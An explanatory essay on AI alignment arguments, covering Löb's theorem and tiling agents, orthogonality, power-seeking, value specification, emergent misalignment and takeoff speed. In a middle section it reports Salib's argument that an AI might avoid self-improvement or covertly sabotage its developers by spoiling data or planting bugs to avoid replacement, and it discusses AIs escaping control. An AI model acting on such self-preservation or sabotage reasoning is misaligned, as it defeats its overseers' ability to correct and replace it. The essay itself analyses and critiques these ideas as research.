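A theorem of mathematical logic makes it difficult to use one checker for every change. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, the name refers to the repeating pattern formed when an agent builds a similar or slightly better version of itself, which then builds another.

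Suppose an agent A must prove in some formal system, such as ordinary arithmetic, that an action is safe before taking it. A is considering whether to build B, which reasons in the same system but much faster. If A could work out in advance everything B will do, it would have little use for B. So A has to approve B's decisions in general, by proving that any action B proves safe really is safe. Because B uses the same system as A, this requires A to prove that its own system is trustworthy.

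This seems a small thing to ask, since A relies on the system already. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, rules it out. According to the theorem, if a system proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S. A system can therefore vouch for its own proofs only in the case of statements that it can prove anyway. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that the system proves "if S is provable, then S".
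2. Arithmetic can express claims about what is provable, including claims that refer to themselves. So there is a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then S".
3. Suppose L is provable. Then the system proves what L amounts to, "if L is provable, then S". It also proves that L is provable, because it can check the proof of L. From these two it proves S.
4. The system can go through step 3 itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then S is provable". Together with step 1, this gives "if L is provable, then S".
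5. That is what L amounts to, so the system has now proved L. Since L is provable, S follows.

Now let S be "filling the city with nerve gas is safe". If A could prove that B's safety proofs are always right, it could prove the supposition in step 1 for this S, and therefore that the gas is safe. It could prove any other action safe in the same way, so its proofs of safety would be worthless. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes the same problem for a machine that is about to rewrite itself. The machine needs assurance that whatever it proves afterwards will be true, but it can't affirm even that its present reasoning is sound.

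One remedy is to give A an extra axiom asserting that B's system is sound. A can then approve B, but B lacks the axiom, so it can approve only a successor with a still weaker system. An agent could start with a billion such axioms and use up one at each change, but its last descendant could not approve a successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency* reports, however, that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify switching on the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power.

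Other researchers have changed the logic or given up proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the obstacle to three ordinary rules of reasoning, combined with sentences that refer to themselves. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use logics with those rules. The paper offers two logics that avoid the obstacle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not arise for agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would keep their properties. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, which means choosing the action with the best average result, weighted by probability. The field is small, and *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with the tiling problem, was written by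 someone working on it without funding.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a more basic objection. AI succeeded after researchers moved from logic to statistical learning, and an agent must assume some probabilities about its surroundings before it can prove anything about them, so its proofs are no more reliable than statistical estimates. This is a strong argument against proofs that an action is safe. It is weaker against a proof that a piece of code still contains the same goal, because code on a reliable chip behaves much more predictably than the outside world.

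Löb's theorem does not imply that goals drift, because an agent that insisted on proof would refuse to change. The little progress its proponents had made is better evidence that the problem is hard. Nine years after Yudkowsky called a stable invariant "relatively straightforward", MIRI admitted that it could not describe how to achieve stable self-improvement even with infinite computing power.

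### Whether anyone could prove it at all

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, thought for a while that nobody could ever prove a powerful AI Friendly. According to Artir, Legg sketched a proof of this around 2006, but it did not hold up. As one of Artir's readers reconstructed the argument, proving that an AI is powerful and safe requires proving that it is powerful, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem is an obstacle to proving that. The theorem says that any consistent system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. Legg did prove a related result in his doctoral thesis, that very powerful methods of prediction exist but are necessarily complex and cannot be discovered through mathematical analysis.

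The same reader suggested that researchers could get around this by proving only that *if* the machine is powerful, it is safe.

Yudkowsky's own answer was that engineers need only one design they can verify, as they do with chips. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre in Cambridge, later made the same point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. It was answering a different paper, which had argued from the theory of computation that nobody could contain a superintelligence. CSER drew a comparison with mathematics, where Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

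That refutes the claim that Friendliness is unprovable in principle, but it doesn't provide a design that is both powerful and provable. Legg's practical objection has held up better than his theorem. In a 2008 comment on Yudkowsky's post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that anyone who tries to solve Friendliness without a concrete design will probably miss important things. Artir similarly expected the first superintelligence to come from tinkering with machine learning rather than from a design already proved safe, and large neural networks did come from a great deal of trial and error. According to a later note on Artir's post, Artir had become more optimistic about Friendly AI.

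### When a goal stops meaning anything

An AI might preserve its goal and then discover that the goal refers to nothing. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an AI that is supposed to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and finds that there are no souls. The AI now has nothing to pursue, even though the code that states its goal is intact and any proof that the code would stay intact still holds.

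Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, thought a goal such as making human life as meaningful as possible might fail in the same way. He could guarantee that a goal would stay well defined only if it was to maximise a physical quantity, such as entropy or the amount of computation in the universe, and he saw no reason to think that maximising any of these would keep people alive.

This is a gap in the Gandhi argument, because Gandhi is never in doubt about what killing is. One response is to give the AI an indirect goal, which Yudkowsky and colleagues had already suggested for a different reason. They pointed out that an AI with the explicit moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They suggested that the AI might instead do what people would have told it to do if they knew everything it knows. With that goal, an AI that found no souls could ask what people would want once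 they had learned the same thing. This handles the souls example, but it assumes that there is a fact about what people would want, and the AI might find that there is no such fact either.

Tegmark also doubted that minds keep their goals as they become more intelligent. Children grow up and want other things, and adults use contraceptives although evolution shaped them to reproduce. The childhood example does little to weaken the Gandhi argument, since no child decides how its brain will mature. As for contraception, evolution selected for reproduction but left people with a desire for sex, among other things, and Tegmark himself says that people are loyal to those desires. People who use contraceptives therefore haven't abandoned a goal of spreading their genes, because they never started with one. The example shows that a mind's goals can differ from whatever the process that made it was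 selecting for. That should worry anyone who produces an AI by training, because the AI may likewise end up with goals that differ from what the training selected for.

### An AI that would rather not improve

The law professor Peter Salib sees the difficulty of keeping goals as a reason for optimism. If nobody knows how to build a more capable AI that shares its maker's goals, an AI does not know either, and an improved version of itself would threaten the AI for the same reasons it would threaten people. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) concludes that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. He adds that words like "want" and "fear" can be read as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system would act.

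Salib argues that an AI may be unable to pass its goal on to its successor. He gives the example of an AI that got its abilities by being rewarded for making paperclips. It may have come to value something slightly different that earned the reward, such as bending metal into a paperclip shape. If it trains a successor on the same reward, the successor may discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The human owner gets more paperclips, but for the first AI this outcome is a disaster. To prevent it, the first AI would have to find the goal of bending among the billions of numbers in its own network, which people do not know how to do either. Making exact copies of itself may not help, because if its goal is "metal that I bend", every copy is a rival for the metal.

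Salib describes an experiment that provides evidence for the learning part of this story. Researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys, rewarding it only for opening chests, in an environment that always had more chests than keys. When they gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

Salib's prediction depends on the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: seeing the danger in self-improvement, improving itself, and aligning its successors with its own goals. An AI that learns to align successors first can improve itself as soon as it is able. One that sees the danger first will wait until it has solved alignment. Salib expects the abilities to arrive in order of difficulty. Most people can follow the argument that self-improvement is dangerous, only a few can advance the state of the art in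 AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at about the human level, at least if the AIs can influence it.

Some improvements carry little risk to an AI's goals, which weakens the case for waiting. An AI could run on faster chips, write itself better tools, or make copies that delete themselves after a day's work. Salib concedes that better hardware is relatively safe, but he argues that an AI might have to build a semiconductor factory to get it, which people would have a good chance of noticing. But an AI that can rent computers might not need a factory. A series of safe improvements could also make it clever enough to attempt the dangerous ones.

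Waiting is also risky for the AI because, as Salib points out, people tend to stop running old models when they have better ones. He sees this as another reason for an AI to slow human research, perhaps by spoiling data or planting bugs. But an AI that expects its owners to replace it next year might just as reasonably risk building its own successor, which would at least have some chance of sharing its goals. And an AI that secretly sabotages its developers has already escaped their control, even if the sabotage delays something worse.

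The evidence so far supports Salib's ordering but not the behaviour he inferred from it. Models could explain the danger by 2024, when he judged that GPT-4 was not yet very good at AI research. Since then, Anthropic's models have learned to make AI training code run many times faster, and alignment remains unsolved. Salib expected AIs to hold back in this situation, yet Claude writes most of the new code at Anthropic, which will train its replacement. People decide to build the next model, as Salib allowed they might. Current models may also lack the lasting goals he assumes, in which case neither his argument nor the Gandhi argument applies to them.

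### Networks with no separate goal to hold fixed

If a neural network has goals, they are mixed in with everything else it has learned, so its developers can't lock the code that contains them or prove that a round of training won't change them. They can measure how the network behaves before and after an update and decide whether to keep it. More and more AI systems propose changes to themselves, and often another program, such as a test suite or an automated reviewer, decides whether to keep them.

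Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved that no such gatekeeping program can always reach a decision while accepting every improvement and rejecting everything else. The proof uses an update that runs the gatekeeper on itself, then works badly if accepted and well if rejected. Making decisions at random does not help, and neither does hiding the gatekeeper's code, since the update exists whether or not anyone can find it. A gatekeeper that requires proof of improvement never accepts a bad update, but it misses infinitely many good ones.

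This is a worst-case result, and Moser and colleagues do not claim that useful gatekeepers are impossible. A gatekeeper that tests a limited number of candidates, each for a limited time, can be perfectly reliable about the score it measures, but that score can rise while the system gets worse. Suppose a program can solve ten tasks, but takes longer than the test allows, so it scores zero. Each update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. The gatekeeper accepts each update, correctly by its own measure, because the score rises. After five updates, the score has risen from zero to five, but the program can solve only five of the original ten tasks.

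The survival formula assumes rare accidents, so it does not describe this kind of failure, in which every update does damage and the test rewards it. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the test from time to time with a longer limit, which would expose the loss. They do not know how fast such drift could grow if the system adapted to the schedule of repeat tests. Their theorems apply only to fully automatic gatekeepers, which leaves room for human judgement.

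Developers who cannot prove that a system is safe can still make a safety case, as industries such as nuclear power and aviation do. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The evidence for an AI might include test results, studies of its internal workings and limits on what it can access. A safety case is weaker than a proof because its conclusion can be false even if all the evidence is accurate.

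A safety case also has less to cover, because it is about one version in one setting. People can write a new one for the next version, so the number of generations matters rather than the number of code edits. If each generation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through review with corrupted goals, the goals have a 98% chance of surviving twenty generations. At one in a hundred, the chance is 82%. Both error rates are far less demanding than 10^-11, but nobody yet knows how to establish even one in a hundred for a system whose abilities keep changing. The advantage also lasts only as long as people review each generation before it builds the next.

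## Why the outcome is expected to be bad unless it is made good

An AI that keeps its goals through a billion changes is only as good as the goals it started with. Yudkowsky and his colleagues expected those goals to be bad unless somebody took great care over them. Four of the theses MIRI listed in 2013 explain why: that intelligence can serve almost any goal, that most goals call for resources and self-protection, that human values are complicated, and that a goal that captures most of those values may still lead to a worthless future.

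### Any goal can go with high intelligence

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The name compares intelligence and goals to the two axes of a graph, because either can vary without the other. For example, two chess programs can differ enormously in strength even though both have the goal of winning. The stock example is an AI that judges every action by how many paperclips it expects to get. According to the thesis, greater intelligence would make this AI better at getting paperclips but would not change its goal.

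Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. But an AI would need general intelligence to escape human control, and that includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what it is for. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win because the adult sees that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. Müller and Cannon doubt that a machine could be general enough to threaten humanity and still be unable to reflect on its goals.

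Müller and Cannon imagine a superhuman program for the board game Go. In the usual story, the program can work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. Yet it never works out that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit on its reasoning arbitrary.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that being able to consider a claim is different from concluding that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence makes it less likely to believe so. The Go program can likewise consider whether killing everyone would be bad, but if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins" and the number of wins stays the same, it will conclude that it would not be. It would also judge any other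 goal by the goal it has now, as Gandhi does with the pill.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip maximiser could not see beyond its narrow view. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been just paperclips, but something like "paperclips until I find a worthier goal". He allows for exceptions involving another agent. For example, a stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promise to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then adopt the new goal because doing so results in more paperclips.

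Häggström's reply works for an agent with one clear and fixed goal. Müller and Cannon's evidence comes from people, who have many half-formed goals and revise them, and an AI might be similar. Häggström also leaves open whether there are moral facts that hold whatever an agent wants. If there are, a superintelligence would presumably discover them, but it would also have to act on them. Kant thought that reason alone could move an agent to do so, while Hume thought that a desire was also needed. The moral facts also might not favour us. Müller and Cannon mention some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, although they do not advocate it.

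### From possible to likely

If the orthogonality thesis is true, nobody can count on a machine being kind just because it is clever. But the thesis is only about which minds are possible, not how likely each one is. Most of the strings a keyboard can produce are gibberish, but what people type usually makes sense because they are trying to say something. Similarly, how likely an AI is to have a harmful goal depends on how people build it.

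*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people go without justification from saying harmful goals are possible to saying they are likely, or even almost certain. In an informal poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the orthogonality thesis to mean that intelligence and goals are unrelated or only extremely weakly related, although the wording may have misled some of them. The post lists several reasons why AIs might turn out well. The most important is that software engineers overwhelmingly do not want to wipe out the world, so they will aim for goals that people can live with, and such goals may not be much harder to build than others.

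The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar complaint in 2016, after Yudkowsky asked which step of the argument he denied. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but thought this a flimsy reason to worry, since people aren't automatically nice either. He thought the argument needed a stronger premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found that plausible, but only because governments would build such AIs on purpose. Yudkowsky replied by asking whether Caplan thought that a paperclip maximiser would be harmless even if it were smarter than us, that it would never become much smarter than us, or that nobody would build one by accident.

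Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was then an adviser to the Singularity Institute, disputed the step from possible to likely disaster in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who succeeded in building advanced AI would be "highly likely to cause an involuntary end to the human race". Goertzel said he could not find a clear argument for this in the Institute's writings, so he put one together himself. In his version, an advanced AI built without a proof that it is Friendly would probably improve very quickly, and, like the vast majority of possible minds, it would probably not fit human values well enough to keep people around. Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from the premises, but he did not accept the premises. He agreed that advanced AI carried significant risks.

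The weak point in this reconstruction is the phrase "the vast majority of possible minds". It matters only if building an AI is like drawing a mind at random, and nobody builds one that way. A better argument is that programmers try to give an AI good goals, but far fewer goals are good than they think. One of Goertzel's readers on LessWrong replied that most programmers underestimate the complexity of human values and settle for crude substitutes. This argument depends on how complicated human values are and how bad the outcome would be if an AI's goals were slightly wrong.

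### Why an indifferent machine might take everything

According to the thesis of convergent instrumental goals, very different final goals call for the same means, so different harmful goals could lead to similar harm. In MIRI's example, a machine needs matter and energy whether its goal is to fill a galaxy with happy beings or with paperclips. It will also usually achieve its goal better if it survives, keeps that goal and becomes more capable. People are made of matter and might try to switch the machine off, so it could have reasons to get rid of them without hating them. MIRI adds that a machine that cared about people would not want to break them up for their atoms, so the thesis doesn't imply that every powerful machine is dangerous.

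In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests how much follows from this. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and grants Bostrom's assumption that her desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. For each way W that the world could turn out, a number D(W) represents how much Sia wants it. These numbers are independent of one another, have the same average, and are equally likely to fall above or below it. Sia picks the action A with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of D(W) × P(W if she does A) over all outcomes W.

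For any two actions, such a Sia is as likely to prefer the one as the other. This holds even if one of them is "seize the world's power stations" and the other is "take up gardening". When she has more than two options, Gallow finds three biases:

- She is somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results. An action that might lead to many different outcomes averages over them, so its expected utility is seldom extreme enough to be the best.
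- In many decisions, she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them.
- She tends to choose actions that leave her more choices later. Suppose she sees ten prizes one at a time and can take only one. The first is her favourite with a probability of one in ten, so she will pass it up 90% of the time.

Only the bias towards keeping her desires is on Bostrom's list. A preference for more choices can conflict with a preference for survival, though the two sound alike. In Gallow's example, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Many more plans begin with Russian roulette than with the safe option, so a Sia with random desires will probably choose roulette.

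He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably say neither.

The randomness in this model is also its main weakness. If Sia's desire for one outcome reveals nothing about her desire for any other, she is as likely to prefer a million paperclips to two million as the other way round. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible has far more structured desires, and it does have a reason to get more metal. Such desires are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, but people might build machines with them more often than machines with random desires. Gallow's result therefore counts against inferring danger from complete ignorance of a machine's goals, but it has little bearing on a machine whose goals have no upper limit and are easier to achieve with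 more resources.

Even then, a resource can be useful to have but not worth getting. Gallow uses himself as an example. He would have more of what he wants if he were a billionaire, but he isn't trying to become one, because of the time it would take. A machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would lose time by first taking over the power grid. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, also separates the claim that power would help an agent from the claim that the agent will seek it. An agent that does seek power may stop well short of extermination. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare such an agent to a state that competes with its neighbours but gives some weight to their people's welfare.

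Philosophers disagree even about goal preservation, which fares best in Gallow's analysis. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent can drop its goal without being irrational. They reason that although it is irrational not to pursue a goal one has, an agent that has dropped its goal no longer has it. They may be right about what rationality requires, but their argument is less reassuring about behaviour, because an agent deciding whether to change its goal still has the old one and can foresee how the change would hurt its chances of achieving it.

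### Complicated values and near misses

The complexity thesis is MIRI's claim that an exact description of human values would be long, even after people had thought their values through and removed the contradictions. MIRI measures this by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A very short program can print "ab" a million times, but a million random letters need a program about as long as the letters themselves. If human values are complex in this sense, a random goal would almost never match them. Each additional bit of description halves the chance, so for a goal that takes 100 bits the chance is already about one in 10^30.

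However, something that takes many words to describe may be easy to point to. Someone who wants *War and Peace* can ask a librarian for it by name without reciting it. A machine that can read books and watch people already has most of the information, so the difficulty depends on how many further instructions it needs. MIRI accepted this and recommended what Bostrom calls "indirect normativity", in which the AI works out the right goal by studying people. The complexity thesis is thus a good argument against writing a goal by hand in a few lines, but it does not show that a machine cannot learn one.

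The fragility thesis is that a goal can be very close to human values and still produce a future with almost no value. MIRI compares this to dialling a telephone number. Getting nine of the ten digits right does not connect you to someone 90% similar to the person you wanted. Its other example is an alien species that shares almost all our values but is much less prone to boredom. The aliens might find the best possible experience and spend most of their computing power replaying it with slight changes in the colours.

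Leaving one value out of a machine's goal ruins the outcome only if the other values cannot make up for it. Suppose people care about safety and freedom, and a machine has 100 units of effort to divide between them. Its goal includes only safety, so it spends all 100 on safety. If the outcome's worth is the effort spent on safety multiplied by the effort spent on freedom, an even split is worth 2,500 and the machine's choice is worth nothing. If its worth is instead the square root of the effort spent on safety plus the square root of the effort spent on freedom, an even split is worth about 14.1 and the machine's choice is worth 10, or 71% as much.

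MIRI claims that this is true of several human values, and the boredom example makes the claim plausible for at least one. It doesn't follow that every small error is fatal. MIRI thought that if two projects both got indirect normativity right, the results might be about equally good even if one project's researchers were 20% kinder.

### What a machine learns from smiles

In 2001, Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise human happiness and then value it. This was an early attempt to point at human values instead of describing them. He dismissed Yudkowsky's worry about molecular smiley faces, arguing that a superintelligence could read human expressions better than any person.

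Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* that examples alone do not determine a category. A black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. Each picture can be either in or out of a category, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible categories. Suppose an AI learns from photographs of smiles, labelled as positive examples, and of frowns, cats, boats and cars, labelled as negative ones. Later it becomes able to make molecular smiley faces, which were not among the photographs. A category that includes them fits the training examples exactly as well as one that leaves them out, so which one the AI adopts depends on how it generalises. Yudkowsky suggested that Hibbard finds the answer obvious because he already knows what he wants the machine to do.

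The counting argument proves less than it seems to. By the same reasoning, programs should fail to recognise cats they have never seen, yet they have become very good at it because their learning methods favour some categories over others. Yudkowsky knew that learning depends on such built-in biases, but he doubted they would match ours in cases nobody had imagined. Neither he nor Hibbard had a machine on which to test this.

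Yudkowsky also objected that even an AI with exactly the right concept of a human smile could get the most smiles by wiring people's faces into position. In 2004 Hibbard had changed his proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's concept of happiness. Yudkowsky thought the machine would then mass-produce whatever it classified as programmers saying "yes".

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, pointed out that the Institute's own plan also relied on a machine that could recognise human emotion, since it called for an AI that changes course when people scream. Hibbard was right that the Institute could not consistently assume good recognition for its own design and bad recognition for his. But his machine would act to produce the expressions it recognised, whereas Yudkowsky's was meant to treat a scream as evidence that it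 had misunderstood something.

### Knowing what people meant

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore thought that the machine in these stories could not exist. His main example is an AI that is told to make people happy and puts everybody on a dopamine drip over their protests. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, he calls all such scenarios logically incoherent. He had argued earlier that a machine that cannot tell happiness from a drip would be just as confused about everything else, so it could never become powerful. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he predicted that such an AI would notice the incoherence in its own design and change itself to be more stable and probably safer.

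He explained in discussions on LessWrong that he had in mind a machine that would weigh thousands of weak constraints at once, much as people use many small clues to recognise a scene. The drip plan conflicts with a huge amount of the machine's information about people, so the machine could adopt it only if thousands of separate checks failed together.

Rob Bensinger, another writer on LessWrong, replied in 2013 that knowing what people want is different from caring about it. A con man may understand his victim's wishes perfectly. The drip machine may know that its programmers would be horrified, and continue, because its goal does not refer to what they meant. Programmers who try to fix this by telling the machine to do what they mean have to put that instruction into the first, weak version, which does not yet understand it. They cannot ask the later superintelligence how to write the code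 it grew from. If they found code that made the machine care about their intentions, they would have solved the Friendliness problem.

Loosemore accused his opponents of assuming that the AI regards its own conclusions as infallible. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, another LessWrong post, denies that Yudkowsky assumes this. In Yudkowsky's story, the AI hears the protests and correctly concludes that people do not want the drip, but this conclusion has no bearing on its goal.

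Bensinger is right that understanding does not produce motivation by itself. Loosemore's machine avoids the problem because it uses the same knowledge to understand people and to choose its plans, and that might be a good way to build one. But Loosemore would have to show that people will build AI this way, not just that they could. Bensinger's point about timing also assumes that programmers have to fix the goal before the machine understands anything. That was natural to assume for a seed AI, but language models learn in a different order.

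### Asking what people would want

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a Friendly AI should aim at coherent extrapolated volition. This was an attempt to direct the AI toward human values without relying on smiles or on the programmers' own morals. He introduced the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A does what he asked but does not help him. Fred's "volition" is to have box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

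The AI would extrapolate much further than this. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Fred's extrapolated volition would then be to let Steve live. The AI would extrapolate everyone's volition in this way, including how people would influence each other as they grew wiser, and act where the results agreed.

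Yudkowsky named three problems that can arise when an AI extrapolates a person's wishes. "Spread" means that the AI cannot predict what the person would want. "Muddle" means that the person's wishes contradict each other, as when Fred will complain whether or not he gets a banana. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is today. When the AI combined people's wishes, a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky soon decided that rules like these did not belong in the starting procedure, which was mainly meant to find out what procedure people would prefer instead.

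The proposal is attractive because it leaves room for moral progress, which a list of rules written in 1800 would have blocked. It also gives rival groups less to fight over. Yudkowsky asked what advice he would give to terrorists who were building a superintelligence and honestly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would not want them to trust their present opinions, so he thought he should not trust his own either.

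The main difficulty is that human wishes may not converge. Hibbard pointed out that an extrapolation is a prediction, and a prediction gives a range of possible futures. There may be no single volition that holds across all of them. Even two people who know all the same facts can weigh liberty against safety differently. Yudkowsky planned for the AI to shut down safely if it found too much chaos, but Hibbard replied that this would not stop anyone else from building a superintelligence by another method.

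The answer may also depend on where the AI starts. Yudkowsky conceded that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different end points, each the best by its own standard. He didn't mind, as long as people ended up in a "Nice Place to Live". But the procedure was supposed to determine what counts as nice, so it cannot use niceness to choose between its results.

A lack of convergence may be fatal to the aim of having an AI direct the whole future by humanity's common will, but bounding the outcomes requires less agreement. People with very different ideas of a good life mostly agree that they do not want to be killed or put on a drip, and that might be enough to rule out the worst outcomes. Either way, nobody has turned the proposal into something a computer could run.

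### What language models have learned

The machines in these arguments were hypothetical, but language models now provide some evidence. They learn by predicting enormous amounts of human writing, and they grasp ordinary human values. A current chatbot can explain why putting everyone on a dopamine drip is a bad way to make people happy, although nobody programmed a definition of happiness into it. It learned this before its developers trained it to behave in any particular way, the reverse of the order Bensinger assumed.

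Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) concluded that part of the problem had turned out easier than MIRI expected. Barnett argued that developers can already ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is acceptable and get about as good an answer as an ordinary person would give, so they have something close to the description of human values that had seemed so hard to write. He did not claim that MIRI had predicted a superintelligence would fail to understand people.

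Yudkowsky and Bensinger replied that the hard part had always been making a machine care about these values. Using a model as a judge may also fail in practice, because a much more capable AI searching for plans that the judge will approve may find plans that it wrongly approves, as Hibbard's machine might with smiles. Barnett's evidence does weaken the complexity thesis as an argument that good goals are almost impossible to specify. But it leaves open whether the specification would still work if a powerful optimiser pursued it, and whether a model that can describe good behaviour will behave well.

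Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope went further in *AI is easy to control* (2023). They argued that developers can read and change every number in a neural network, which no parent can do with a child's brain. They also argued that models learn human values early, before they become capable of anything very dangerous. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that the argument depends on future AI resembling language models, and that systems that learn mostly by trial and error might acquire quite different motives. Access to the numbers is also less useful than it sounds while nobody can say what most of them mean.

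A 2025 experiment shows how training can change a model's values in ways its developers did not intend. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none on these questions. On a broader set that the researchers had chosen in advance, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

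Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests that gave a legitimate purpose for it, such as a computer security class. This model did not become broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone does not explain the change. The misaligned model seems to have also learned from the apparent intention behind the code. This is a problem for developers who hope that a small mistake in training will have only a small effect. But the misaligned model moved towards a recognisable kind of human villainy rather than a random goal, which suggests that its good and bad behaviours are linked in ways it learned from people. The effects of training towards good behaviour might spread just as widely.

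Researchers can also correct some faults once they have found them. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had worked as alignment researchers on small models with open weights. The agents reduced all ten of the failures they worked on, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. This is direct evidence that bad tendencies in trained models can be reduced. But the agents could tell when they were making progress because each failure came with a measurement. They would have had no such guide if a model's goals had gone wrong in a way that nobody had thought to test.

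## Whether self-improvement would outrun human correction

The AI agents that reduced faults in small models at Anthropic had a measurable target and time to try again. Developers of a fast-improving AI might not have that time. If people need six months to notice a bad tendency in an AI, find its cause and train a corrected version, an AI whose ability doubles every two years will be about 19% more capable by then, and the correction will probably still fit. If its ability doubles every month, it will be 64 times as capable, and people will have designed the correction for a much less capable system. Slow improvement would turn the Friendliness problem into a long series of ordinary repairs, and a mistake in the AI's first goals would not have to be fatal.

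### A week or two years

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky thought that an AI would at some point become able to make strong improvements to itself and keep making them. Each improvement would help it find others, until its ability came close to the limits of its hardware. This would happen by the time the AI could write its own textbooks on AI theory, and probably well before. The nickname for this sudden rise was "FOOM".

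Yudkowsky expected the rise to be fast by human standards if it happened at all. A processor that takes two billion steps a second takes about 10^15 steps in a week and a little under 10^19 in a century. He called the range between these numbers a narrow window. A rise could need almost any number of steps, so it would be a coincidence if the number fell within that window. This reasoning assumes that computing speed determines how long the rise takes. If the AI has to wait a month for the result of an experiment, the speed of its processor hardly matters.

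Yudkowsky added that his argument would work as well if the AI's rise took two years instead of one week. One commenter objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. The reply was that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Others argued about whether companies can keep secrets for that long, citing Apple as a company that keeps secrets well and Google as one that doesn't.

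So the two-year version also has to assume that either nobody outside the project notices in time, or those who notice fail to stop it. The first now looks less likely than the second, since several companies say openly that they are working towards self-improving AI. People might notice and still carry on, for reasons that have more to do with competition between developers than with machines.

### How strongly ability feeds on itself

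A one-line equation separates the slow cases from the fast ones:

dI/dt = c I^k

I is the AI's ability, and dI/dt is how fast it is growing. c sets the initial pace, and k measures how strongly ability speeds up further improvement. If k is 0, a more capable AI is no better at improving itself, and ability grows by the same amount every year. If k is 1, an AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast. In the table, each AI starts with an ability of 1, and c is 1 per year.

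| Time | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 18 months | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 23 months | 3.84 | 6.80 | 576 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.39 | No limit |

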